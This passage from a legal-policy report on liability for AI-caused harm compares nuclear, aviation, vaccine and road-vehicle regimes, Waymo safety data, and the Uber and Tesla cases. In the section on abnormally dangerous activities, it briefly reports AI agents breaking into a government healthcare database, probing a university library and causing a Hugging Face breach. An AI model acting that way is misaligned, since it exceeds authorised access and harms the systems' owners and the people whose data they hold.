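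*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) proposes applying market share liability to AI. California's highest court created this doctrine for people injured by DES, a drug that many firms had sold in identical form. A victim who cannot identify which firm made the product recovers from each firm in proportion to its share of the market. Courts have been reluctant to extend the doctrine, and rival AI models differ from one another more than the firms' versions of DES did. These legal devices, like the presumptions in the EU directive, do not depend on a definition of AI.

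Which party is best placed to prevent harm depends on how the system reaches its users. In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) favor rules that give each party along the supply chain an incentive to reduce accidents. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct every copy at once, so it is a good candidate to pay for harm. The developer has far less control when a university takes a copy of the model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, as in one of Ramakrishnan's examples. Making the developer pay in that case would mostly discourage it from sharing models.

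The claim about very large losses applies to few AI systems, but it is the hardest for ordinary tort law to answer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. It can choose between three levels of safety. If the damage occurs, the developer loses everything it has and no more, so under strict liability its choice looks like this:

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of the damage | Cost plus the developer's expected loss | Cost plus everyone's expected loss |
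|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer would choose the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones are much better for everyone. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives, because a careful developer can escape liability. That works if courts accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But if courts insist on the comprehensive measures, the developer saves money by ignoring them and risking bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance for the full loss, priced to reflect the developer's safety, would make the comprehensive measures cheapest, if an insurer would sell it.

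### Nuclear power, aircraft and vaccines

The American nuclear industry faced this insurance problem in the 1950s. Insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor, while a 1957 government study estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Manufacturers were unwilling to build reactors on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

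Congress later made the industry replace the government's share. As of 2024, each large plant carried $500 million of private insurance, and after a bigger accident the operators would have to contribute more than $150 million for every reactor in the country. Liability is capped at the combined total, roughly $16 billion, though Congress has committed to considering further compensation. The operator's cover extends to anyone else who is liable, so it pays the victims even if a valve manufacturer was at fault, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. State law still determines who is liable, but if regulators declare an accident "extraordinary", defendants can no longer avoid liability by showing that they were careful.

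The Act's largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers began paying evacuees' living expenses within days and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. No accident has yet required the operators' shared contributions. The Act therefore worked reasonably well in a modest accident but has not been tested in a catastrophic one. Its scope was also easy to define, because every reactor needs a federal licence and instruments can detect radioactive material.

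Henson (2024), in *I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, proposes umbrella insurance for AI, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. The operators of about 95 reactors would share the cost of a nuclear accident, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so each would have to contribute much more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make only frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, without capping their liability or requiring insurance. Victims could then claim everything the developer owned, but in Ramakrishnan's example that would cover only a fortieth of their loss.

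Aviation got its own liability rules when the industry was young, one crash could ruin an airline, and passengers who crossed several countries could not be sure whose law applied. Under the Warsaw Convention of 1929, an airline had to pay for a passenger's injury or death unless it proved that it had taken all necessary measures, but its liability was capped at 125,000 gold francs, later worth about $8,300. The cap did not apply to wilful misconduct, so bereaved families spent decades trying to prove such misconduct. The Montreal Convention of 1999 removed the cap for injury and death. Since December 2024, an airline has been strictly liable for up to 151,880 special drawing rights, a currency unit of the International Monetary Fund (roughly $200,000, the size of the dosing patient's loss). It must also pay any damages above that amount unless it proves that it was not negligent or that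 someone else was solely to blame.

Whether the convention applies depends on the journey, not on how the aircraft works. It continued to apply when jets replaced propellers, and a passenger has the same claim whether the pilot or the autopilot made the mistake. Lawmakers could copy this for hospital dosing without defining AI, by making hospitals strictly liable for wrong doses from any source.

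Many American states also once had a special rule for damage that aircraft caused on the ground. They adopted a uniform law of 1922 that made aircraft owners pay even if they had been careful. As flying became safer and more familiar, most of those states went back to negligence. Someone who supports strict liability for AI because it is new should expect a similar return to negligence as AI becomes safer and more familiar.

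Childhood vaccines got their own liability rule because lawsuits threatened the supply. In the early 1980s, many American parents sued over brain injuries that they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. Several manufacturers left the market, prices rose steeply, and health officials feared shortages. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a compensation fund, which the government finances with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Families can claim from the fund without proving a defect or carelessness. If an injury on an official list appears within a set time after vaccination, the family does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government can still prove another cause. The Act limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000.

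Families must go to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Act bars all claims for defective design. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits this protection from lawsuits with reviving the vaccine market. By 2025 the fund had paid roughly $5 billion. It works less well for injuries that are not on the list, because the family then has to prove that the vaccine caused the injury. Cases that Congress wanted decided within 240 days have often taken years.

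The government lists the covered vaccines by name, yet claimants still tested the scheme's limits. Some parents who blamed the preservative thimerosal argued that it was a contaminant and not part of the vaccine, which would have let them sue the manufacturers directly. AI as a whole has no comparable list of products and known harms. A narrower scheme could work, for example one that listed approved dosing programs and the usual effects of an overdose. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, sketches a federal compensation scheme with fixed benefits, modelled on workers' compensation, that would replace state tort claims for the harms it covered. Logue would leave financial and legal AI to existing tort and fiduciary law, with some stricter duties.

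### Abnormally dangerous activities

The rule for blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities, which Porcaro would extend to advanced AI, is technology-neutral. It goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself. In the United States, the second *Restatement of Torts* lists six factors for judges to weigh: how likely harm is, how severe it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place where it is carried out, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers.

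Porcaro's July 2026 argument is mainly about hacking. Advanced models are getting better at breaking into computers, and their safeguards will always be imperfect because the models are complex, behave inconsistently and accept free-form input. So some danger to other people's systems remains whatever the developer does. Porcaro would hold both the company that hosts a model and the company that uses it liable for the full damage, so that juries would not have to decide what careful AI research looks like.

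Porcaro has plenty of evidence that harm is likely. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five AI companies in November, agents got into an Australian government healthcare database and tried to hack a university's digital library, among other incidents. Severe harm is harder to show. Porcaro describes the data taken in July's incidents as fairly benign and acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical harm, not to stolen data or financial loss. An attack that shut down a hospital's equipment would be a much better test case.

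These cases often depend on whether care could eliminate the risk. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on a manufacturer whose toxic chemical had leaked from a rail car near Chicago. Careful handling prevents such leaks, so negligence law was adequate. Porcaro's best example has the same weakness, since its facts suggest carelessness more than a danger that no care could remove. By Porcaro's own account, OpenAI tested its model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

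On how common the activity is, Weil points out that very few companies can train a frontier model, because it takes enormous computing resources. But few companies run gas mains either, and the third *Restatement* treats gas mains as common because they reach most homes. Developers could argue that AI models are common for the same reason. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities are likely to spread as more developers catch up, which would weaken the case for strict liability just as the risk became more widespread.

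Blasting is more acceptable in a desert than in a city. For AI, the nearest equivalent to location may be whether a developer tests an agent on an isolated network or on one with internet access. A model that finds security flaws also has mixed value to the community, since it helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. The third *Restatement* drops location and community value as factors. It requires only that the activity be uncommon and create a highly significant, foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

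Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to sellers of dangerous things. A gun shop is not strictly liable for a customer's crime, because the danger lies in the misuse and not in the sale. A developer could make this argument if a customer used its model to write malware, but OpenAI could not make it for the July break-in because it was running the agents itself.

A judge would also have to decide what the activity is. "Using AI" is far too broad, because it would include a dosing program that injures a tenth as many patients as pharmacists do. "Running agents that can hack, on a network connected to the internet" is more promising. Even then, Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish between a model that carries out attacks by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple code. They differ in how much harm each is likely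 to cause, and a court weighs likely harm against benefits in a negligence case. But the doctrine lets a judge describe the danger after seeing what happened, whereas a legislature has to define AI in advance.

### The dispute over a separate regime

Scholars disagree about whether any of this justifies separate treatment for AI as a whole. In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) argues against strict liability for all AI harms because an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks, and because negligence and product liability have coped with new technologies before. Henderson also argues that no current theory of tort law could justify one system for AI and another for everything else. Henderson would, however, accept field-specific legislation for potential catastrophes.

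*Just Strict Liability* offers the kind of theory that Henderson says is missing. On this view, people owe each other a kind of care that only a human can give. A company that hands the work to a machine knowingly stops providing that care, and should pay for the harm that follows even if its decision was reasonable. The theory would explain why the hospital owes more to the model's patient than to the pharmacist's. But a fixed-formula calculator, like an AI model, cannot notice that a patient looks frightened. The theory therefore supports strict liability for replacing people with machines of either kind, and does not answer Henderson's objection to a rule for AI alone.

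Soyer and Tettenborn also support strict liability for injury and death, but for different reasons. They reject the European Parliament's idea of sorting AI systems by risk, because they think the rule should depend on what the victim has lost. Under their scheme, the claimant would have to show that the system had failed to do what people could reasonably expect of it. Businesses that use AI and businesses that supply it could both be liable, but they would keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Soyer and Tettenborn argue that physical injury can ruin people who have no insurance, that victims often cannot avoid the systems that injure them, and that the law already imposes strict liability for injuries from defective products. None of these reasons is specific to AI. If English law comes to treat software as a product, as the Law Commission proposes, most of the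 case for a separate scheme disappears.

Lior thinks existing doctrines are flexible enough to handle AI. Companies know that AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, so a court can find the resulting harm foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the specific accident. Lior would also apply vicarious liability, treating the AI as a subordinate of whoever has the most control over it. Employers are not liable for harm an employee causes on a private detour from work, but Lior thinks this exception cannot apply to AI agents, because they have no private lives.

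This would change the law more than Lior suggests, because a program cannot commit the wrong that vicarious liability requires. Ramakrishnan notes that many proposals that look like negligence rules, including Abbott's, impose strict liability, because they make a company pay for its machine's "negligence" even when the company was careful.

Supporters of strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI make a narrower claim than the one Henderson attacks. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier development with blasting or keeping a tiger, and Henson relies on developers' admissions that they do not know what their technology can do. Neither argument fits a dosing program with a long safety record. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose varying the rule with the use and the harm. They recognise that this runs against the history of the common law, which has moved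 over centuries from many separate rules towards a more uniform standard of care. Soyer and Tettenborn accept that there may be exceptions, and would consider strict liability for property damage caused by self-driving vehicles.

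## Road vehicles, where both kinds of rule are in force

Road traffic already has liability rules that vary with the use, as Abraham and Sharkey propose for AI. Human drivers, driver-assistance software and fully automated systems cause the same kinds of crash on the same streets, but countries differ in how they assign liability for them. American states mostly apply negligence to drivers and product liability to cars. Britain has a special rule for self-driving vehicles. Germany holds a car's keeper liable for the harm the car causes, whether a person or software was driving.

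The legal differences often follow a scale of automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, explains the relevant levels. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but a person must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the car drives itself in specified conditions, and a person must be ready to intervene when it requests help. At Level 4, the car needs no human supervision within its specified conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4.

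### One collision under three legal systems

Suppose a car runs a red light in low sun and injures a pedestrian, whose treatment and lost earnings total $200,000. In one version, a human driver fails to notice the light. In a second, a Level 2 system is steering while the person in the driver's seat looks at a phone. In a third, the car is an empty robotaxi whose software misread the signal because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have exposed.

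In California, the first version is routine. Car accidents produce more personal injury lawsuits than any other kind of accident, according to the National Academies, so lawyers and insurers know how to value them. Running a red light breaks a safety law, so the court presumes the driver was negligent. Collecting the money may be the harder problem, because the state's minimum insurance covers only $30,000 for one injured person.

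In the second version, the pedestrian has the same claim against the driver, who should have been watching the road. The pedestrian can also sue the carmaker for a defective design, but that claim requires experts and may fail. *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019), by the law firm Skadden, notes that many states generally do not hold a manufacturer liable if it took reasonable care and its product was state of the art. If both defendants are liable, California law lets the pedestrian collect the whole $200,000 from either one, but each owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

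The robotaxi has no driver to sue. No comprehensive federal statute covers liability for self-driving cars, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes, so the pedestrian has to use the state's ordinary law against the company. A claim that the company was careless fails on the assumed facts. A product claim might succeed, particularly since California makes the manufacturer justify a design that caused an injury, but the company could argue that it sells rides, not cars. California's AB 316 stops the company from blaming the car's autonomy, but that doesn't prove the car was defective. The pedestrian could therefore lose over a mistake that would have made a human driver liable almost automatically. If the claim succeeds, the company can pay, because California requires companies that test or deploy autonomous vehicles to have $5 million of insurance or equivalent security.

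British law treats the first two versions much as California does. The pedestrian must prove that the driver owed a duty of care, which is rarely disputed, and broke it (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, 2019). The third version falls under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which applies when a car is "driving itself", meaning that nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the resulting injury. The pedestrian does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

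The insurer can then sue anyone who would have been liable to the pedestrian, usually the manufacturer, but its claim is no stronger than the pedestrian's would have been. If the misreading came from software that the manufacturer installed at the factory, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 may apply. If it came from a later download, the defendant can argue that intangible software isn't a product, and Soyer and Tettenborn thought this argument would usually succeed. If it does, the insurer bears the loss and recovers it through premiums. The 2018 Act leaves the law on defective software as uncertain as before, but the dispute is between two companies that can afford experts.

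Under the Act, a pedestrian who is partly to blame receives less compensation, as in an ordinary claim. But the Act does not explain what it means for a car to "cause" an accident when the car has driven faultlessly and somebody falls into its path. A court could read the word to require some error in the driving, which would bring back part of the argument about fault. Owners must also keep the software current. If a car injures a pedestrian because its owner knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer must still pay, but it can try to recover the money from the owner.

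Ministers were supposed to list the vehicles to which the 2018 Act applied. They had listed none by May 2024, when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act, which replaces the list with a system of authorisation. The new Act requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and gives regulators powers over the company behind the system. Injured people will still claim under the 2018 Act. As of mid-2025, the government planned to have the new system fully working in the second half of 2027.

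German law compensates the pedestrian without a special rule. Since 1909 it has made the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually the person or firm that runs it at its own expense, liable without proof of fault for injuries caused by its operation. Since 2002 the keeper's only general defence against a pedestrian has been force majeure, which covers neither a distracted driver nor a software error. The pedestrian can claim directly from the keeper's insurer in all three versions of the collision. The rule is actor-neutral in both wording and effect because it holds every keeper strictly liable.

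German lawmakers added one provision for automation. In 2017 they doubled the caps on a keeper's strict liability for accidents caused by highly or fully automated driving. The caps are normally €5 million for all the deaths and injuries in one accident and €1 million for property damage. The increase would make no difference to a pedestrian with a $200,000 loss, but it could matter if an automated car hit a coach and injured many passengers.

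The person in the driver's seat is less well protected in Germany than in Britain. In Germany, someone injured while driving cannot claim under the keeper's strict liability, and a person who switches on a Level 3 system still counts as the driver. If the system then swerves into a tree, the injured driver has to bring a product claim against the manufacturer. In Britain, the insurer would have to compensate that driver too, unless the accident was wholly due to the driver's carelessness in switching the system on.

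For robotaxis, the keeper and the developer may be the same company. Waymo is preparing to start a driverless service in Germany with the insurer Allianz Partners, whose cover will include both motor fleet insurance and product liability, according to *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026). If one company would owe the pedestrian the same amount as keeper or as manufacturer, nobody gains much from arguing about which law applies.

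### A computer driver with a human driver's duties

An American state could close the gap in the robotaxi case without adopting keeper liability. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". This legal fiction would let an injured person bring an ordinary negligence claim against the manufacturer. A court would judge how the car drove, and the manufacturer would pay if the driving was negligent.

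In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen describe the standard as what an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have done in similar circumstances. An average driver would be a lower standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The pedestrian would show that the robotaxi ran a red light and that an attentive driver would have stopped. The manufacturer could still argue that the pedestrian was partly to blame, as any driver could.

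This resembles Abbott's reasonable computer test, but the manufacturer would not first have to prove that its cars are safer than people. Widen and Koopman would also keep product liability alongside the negligence claim, but reserve it for the cases it usually covers, because proving a software defect in every minor collision would cost too much. Their wording would be specific to one technology, but the rule would treat a person and a program nearly alike.

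Widen and Koopman also want the fiction of a computer driver for a constitutional reason: they fear that control over liability would otherwise drift from the states to the federal government. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, so it is unclear which should regulate driving done by software. California has had to adapt its traffic enforcement too. A paper for a California State Assembly hearing describes new regulations that let police issue notices of noncompliance for violations by autonomous vehicles.

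Cars that share control with a person are harder to fit into the scheme. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, by Widen and Koopman, describes four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. The rules for moving between modes determine who is mainly responsible for avoiding harm. AutoVision News reported that Koopman told American lawmakers the computer driver should owe the duty of care whenever it is steering. The duty could return to the human if the computer requested a handover or the human ignored warnings to pay attention, but the human would first get 10 seconds of protection.

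The 10-second period could make the manufacturer liable in the second version of the collision, even though the driver was looking at a phone. Suppose the car warns the driver eight seconds before it reaches the red light. The duty would pass back to the driver only after 10 seconds, and the car would hit the pedestrian before then. The driver might still be liable, because Koopman and Widen also expect people to intervene when it is reasonable to think they would know to. A fixed period makes the outcome easier to predict, but this second rule brings back some of the uncertainty.

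The proposal has met several objections. Ramakrishnan's criticism of Abbott applies equally here, because the manufacturer would in fact be strictly liable, however carefully it had designed the system. But an employer is also liable for a careless driver, however carefully it hired them. Widen and Koopman in effect treat the manufacturer as the employer of its software, which is justified because only the manufacturer can improve how the software drives.

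A German government ethics commission said in 2017 that product liability should govern harm caused by computer drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue instead that fault-based law assigns responsibility more cheaply in ordinary accidents. Their argument is stronger in America than in Germany, where a pedestrian can already recover from the vehicle's keeper without proving fault or a defect. A legislature that only wanted quick compensation could copy the German rule and let the companies dispute liability afterward.

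Other critics reject special treatment altogether. In April 2026, Reason Foundation told state senators in *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that singling out these vehicles was unnecessary for their safe operation. That is a fair objection to a rule that adds a burden only because a computer was driving, but it has less force against Widen and Koopman, who are trying to give a robotaxi's victim the same claim that a human driver's victim already has.

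A human standard also fits some machine errors badly. Robotaxis sometimes brake hard for no reason that the driver behind can see, and the law usually blames the driver behind if they crash. An attentive person would not brake for no reason, so a court could find the computer driver negligent, but only if someone questions the presumption that the driver behind is at fault. The standard also does not penalise a machine for failing to avoid a crash that no human could have avoided, even if its sensors and reaction times should have let it do so. Abbott would raise the standard as machines improve, whereas Koopman and Widen leave such cases largely to product liability and regulation.

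Naming the manufacturer as the defendant also raises a practical difficulty. One company may build the car, another may write the driving software, and a fleet operator may forget to clean the sensors. A statute would have to specify which of them is liable to the pedestrian and how they divide the cost afterwards.

### What insurance claims show about Waymo

Driving is one of the few fields where a program's record can be compared with that of people doing the same job. Swiss Re, a reinsurer with data on a very large number of motor claims, has worked with Waymo on two such comparisons. The first, which Waymo (2023) announced, covered 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel. It found no bodily injury claims and significantly fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have had.

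The second study covered 25.3 million driverless miles to July 2024 in those cities as well as Los Angeles and Austin. NBC Bay Area reported the number of claims and the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The rates in the table are those numbers divided by the mileage.

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
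|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 0.36 | 3.08 |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 0.08 | 1.03 |

The reductions are 88% for property damage and 92% for bodily injury. Part of such a gap could come from comparing new cars with old ones. A car with automatic emergency braking can look safer than the average car even if its automated driving makes it more dangerous, which Koopman and Widen call a "risk subsidy". The study therefore also used a benchmark of human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021 with modern safety equipment. Against those, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, according to Waymo (2024), so newer equipment explains very little of the difference.

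Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. If claims occur independently and the human benchmark is exact, two claims are consistent with a true reduction of about 72% to 99%. Even the low end would be a large improvement. The independence assumption is more questionable, because every car runs the same software. A bad update or a citywide power cut could cause many crashes at once, and Koopman and Widen warn that a record from normal conditions would not predict them.

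Waymo has driven much further since then. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on how to price insurance for autonomous vehicles, puts the total at 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and more than 200 million by February 2026. Its claims data still come from the second study, which covered 25.3 million miles, about an eighth of the February total.

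Outside researchers have compared crashes instead of claims. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies have to report minor incidents that most motorists would never report to the police, such as scraping the underside of a car while turning into a parking lot. The researchers therefore read each description and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. They found 64, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

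The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. The study excluded human drivers' freeway travel because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time, so its findings do not extend to freeway driving. The findings also depend on the researchers' judgement about what people would report, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

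The crash study probably shows a smaller reduction than the claims study partly because it counts crashes regardless of blame. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. When another vehicle rear-ends a Waymo, the other driver's insurer usually pays. Claims against Waymo therefore reflect legal responsibility more closely than crash counts do, but Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, acknowledged that insurers pay claims for many reasons other than responsibility.

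If each bodily injury claim cost $200,000, these figures would put the cost of claims at about $16,000 per million miles for Waymo and $206,000 for human drivers. Even if strict liability led to five times as many successful claims against Waymo, the company would still pay less than half as much per mile as human drivers. As in the dosing example, strict liability would put a machine at a disadvantage only if it were barely safer than a person, and Waymo's record is much better than human drivers'.

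Insurers want more evidence before they change their prices. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reported in July that their trade association, NAMIC, said it needed credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs. Waymo is the only robotaxi company in the IIHS study that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. A liability rule that depended on a company's average safety would be unworkable for Waymo's competitors unless the law made them publish their mileage.

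Death rates take even longer to measure. Koopman and Widen put the human rate in America at roughly one death per 74 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 7% chance of driving 200 million miles without killing anyone, so even a fleet that drove that far without a death would have only moderately strong evidence that it was safer than human drivers.

Average safety is much less useful for deciding who was at fault in a particular crash. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, began investigating a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. To decide whether that car drove negligently, a court would need to know when the child became visible and what an attentive driver would have done. It could not learn either from Waymo's low average rate of injury claims. Koopman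 and Widen also observe that saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide.

Claims data are also limited as a legal standard because the number of claims depends on the law. The same crashes would produce more successful claims against Waymo under German keeper liability than under American negligence law. A safety threshold based on American claim rates would therefore partly reflect how hard it is to sue in America.

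### Uber's cars that were not "autonomous"

Rules that depend on the level of automation give companies a reason to care how a car is classified. On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing autonomous vehicles. *Self driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015) reproduces the state's definition, which excluded driver-assistance systems that could not drive the car "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Uber argued that its cars needed a person to monitor them at all times and so were no more autonomous than a Tesla on Autopilot.

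Uber's argument fitted some of the wording but was hard to reconcile with the regulations as a whole. California's 2014 regulations covered testing autonomous vehicles with a test driver on board. If a test driver's presence meant that a car was not autonomous, those regulations would have applied to almost nothing. The state's motor vehicle department rejected Uber's reading and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no special permit and whose governor publicly welcomed the company.

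Uber's legal argument is on record, and so is the governor's wish to attract companies that disliked California's rules. A permit would also have required Uber to report crashes and the times a person had to take over from the software. Uber plausibly wanted to avoid publishing those figures, though this is an inference. It presented its refusal as a matter of principle and obtained a California permit a few months later.

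The dispute was also about permits, not liability. A pedestrian hit by one of the cars could have sued for negligence or a defective product in either state, whether or not the car was legally "autonomous". Uber's move is therefore good evidence that a company will relocate to avoid a regulator, but not that it will do so to avoid paying victims.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. The driver was watching her phone. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight.

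Uber had relied on monitoring to keep its cars outside California's definition, and that monitoring had failed. The move to Arizona may not have caused the death, because California also allowed testing with a single person behind the wheel. California's reporting rules might have exposed problems earlier, but nobody can know whether they would have prevented this crash.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no court decided how its classification affected liability. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Koopman uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a shared system fails. The criminal outcome in Tempe fits that description quite well, although the operator's conduct was hard to defend.

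### Tesla's driver-assistance label in court

Tesla classifies Autopilot as Level 2 driver assistance, so the owner is legally the driver and must keep watching the road. The most important test of this classification was *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

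Tesla argued that McGee had been reckless and that nothing was wrong with the car. On 1 August 2025 a Miami jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. According to the defence law firm WSHB, this was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

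The driver-assistance label did not protect Tesla from the product claim, because a driver-assistance system can also be defective, but it did reduce the compensation Tesla owed. Under Florida law each party pays only its own share of the damages, and McGee's share was about $86 million, far more than most motorists could pay. If the same crash had involved a robotaxi, there would have been no human driver to assign that share to. Carmakers therefore have a financial reason to keep a legally responsible person in the driver's seat, at least in states that divide damages this way.

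Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she said that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. Business groups have supported Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, and to the size of the punitive award. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

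The appeal's first point matters more for other cases, because if a carmaker cannot be liable for leaving out safeguards that its competitors also leave out, the industry largely sets its own standard for assistance software. If the appeal succeeds only on the second point, future victims can still bring the product claim but have less leverage in settlement talks.

A Florida bill from state senator Tom Leek would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but Electrek reports that the arguments for it overlap with those the state attorney general's office has since made in the appeal.

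The Level 2 label describes Autopilot accurately, since the system needs a person to supervise it. The label also keeps the driver responsible and the system outside California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles. Tesla may have chosen it for those benefits, but that is an inference, and the verdict did not depend on it. Tesla's marketing complicates the inference, because a company interested only in limiting its liability probably would not have named the system "Autopilot". The victims' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that Tesla had misrepresented what the system could do. California's regulators pursued the marketing separately, and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) links to a report that Tesla avoided a halt to its sales there.

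Britain's 2024 Act addresses this mismatch by making it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. This stops a company from advertising automation while relying on the driver's responsibility, but does not stop it from classifying a capable system as mere assistance.

A draft Chinese traffic law appears to make the carmaker responsible for crashes and violations while a Level 3 system is active (Huang, 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*). If the law passes, a carmaker could limit its liability by selling the same system as Level 2, or by designing it to return control to the driver just before a crash. American crash-reporting rules already address the second tactic by requiring companies to report a crash if the automation was engaged at any time in the previous 30 seconds,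 and a liability statute could use the same window.

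## How the law defines AI and how definitions are gamed

A court applying an AI-specific liability rule must decide whether the software counts as AI, because the victim's claim or the developer's immunity exists only if it does. An ordinary negligence claim doesn't require the court to classify the software. Lawmakers have used four kinds of test to define AI, which most statutes combine: the technique behind the program, its capability or autonomy, the job it does, and the amount of computation used to train it.

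A technique-based definition classifies a program by how the developer built it, for example whether the program learned its method from data. This makes some sense in the wrong-dose case, because errors in learned models are the hardest to trace to anyone's carelessness. But a developer can often get similar results from a method outside the definition.

Vehicle law uses autonomy as its test, which is why Uber insisted that its cars needed constant human monitoring. An easy way around such a test is to add a person, such as a pharmacist who approves every dose without really checking it.

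If a rule applies based on what software is used for, a company may not be able to avoid it by changing the software's method or adding a person to the process, so it has to describe the software's job differently. For example, it might say that a program that recommends doses "displays reference information". A use test also doesn't have to mention AI. A rule could cover all dosing software, whether or not it uses AI, and so be neutral between types of software.

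Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a stand-in for dangerous abilities. Developers can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. It has almost no connection with dosing errors, since a small program can make a fatal one as easily as a large program can.

### Three dosing programs under two definitions

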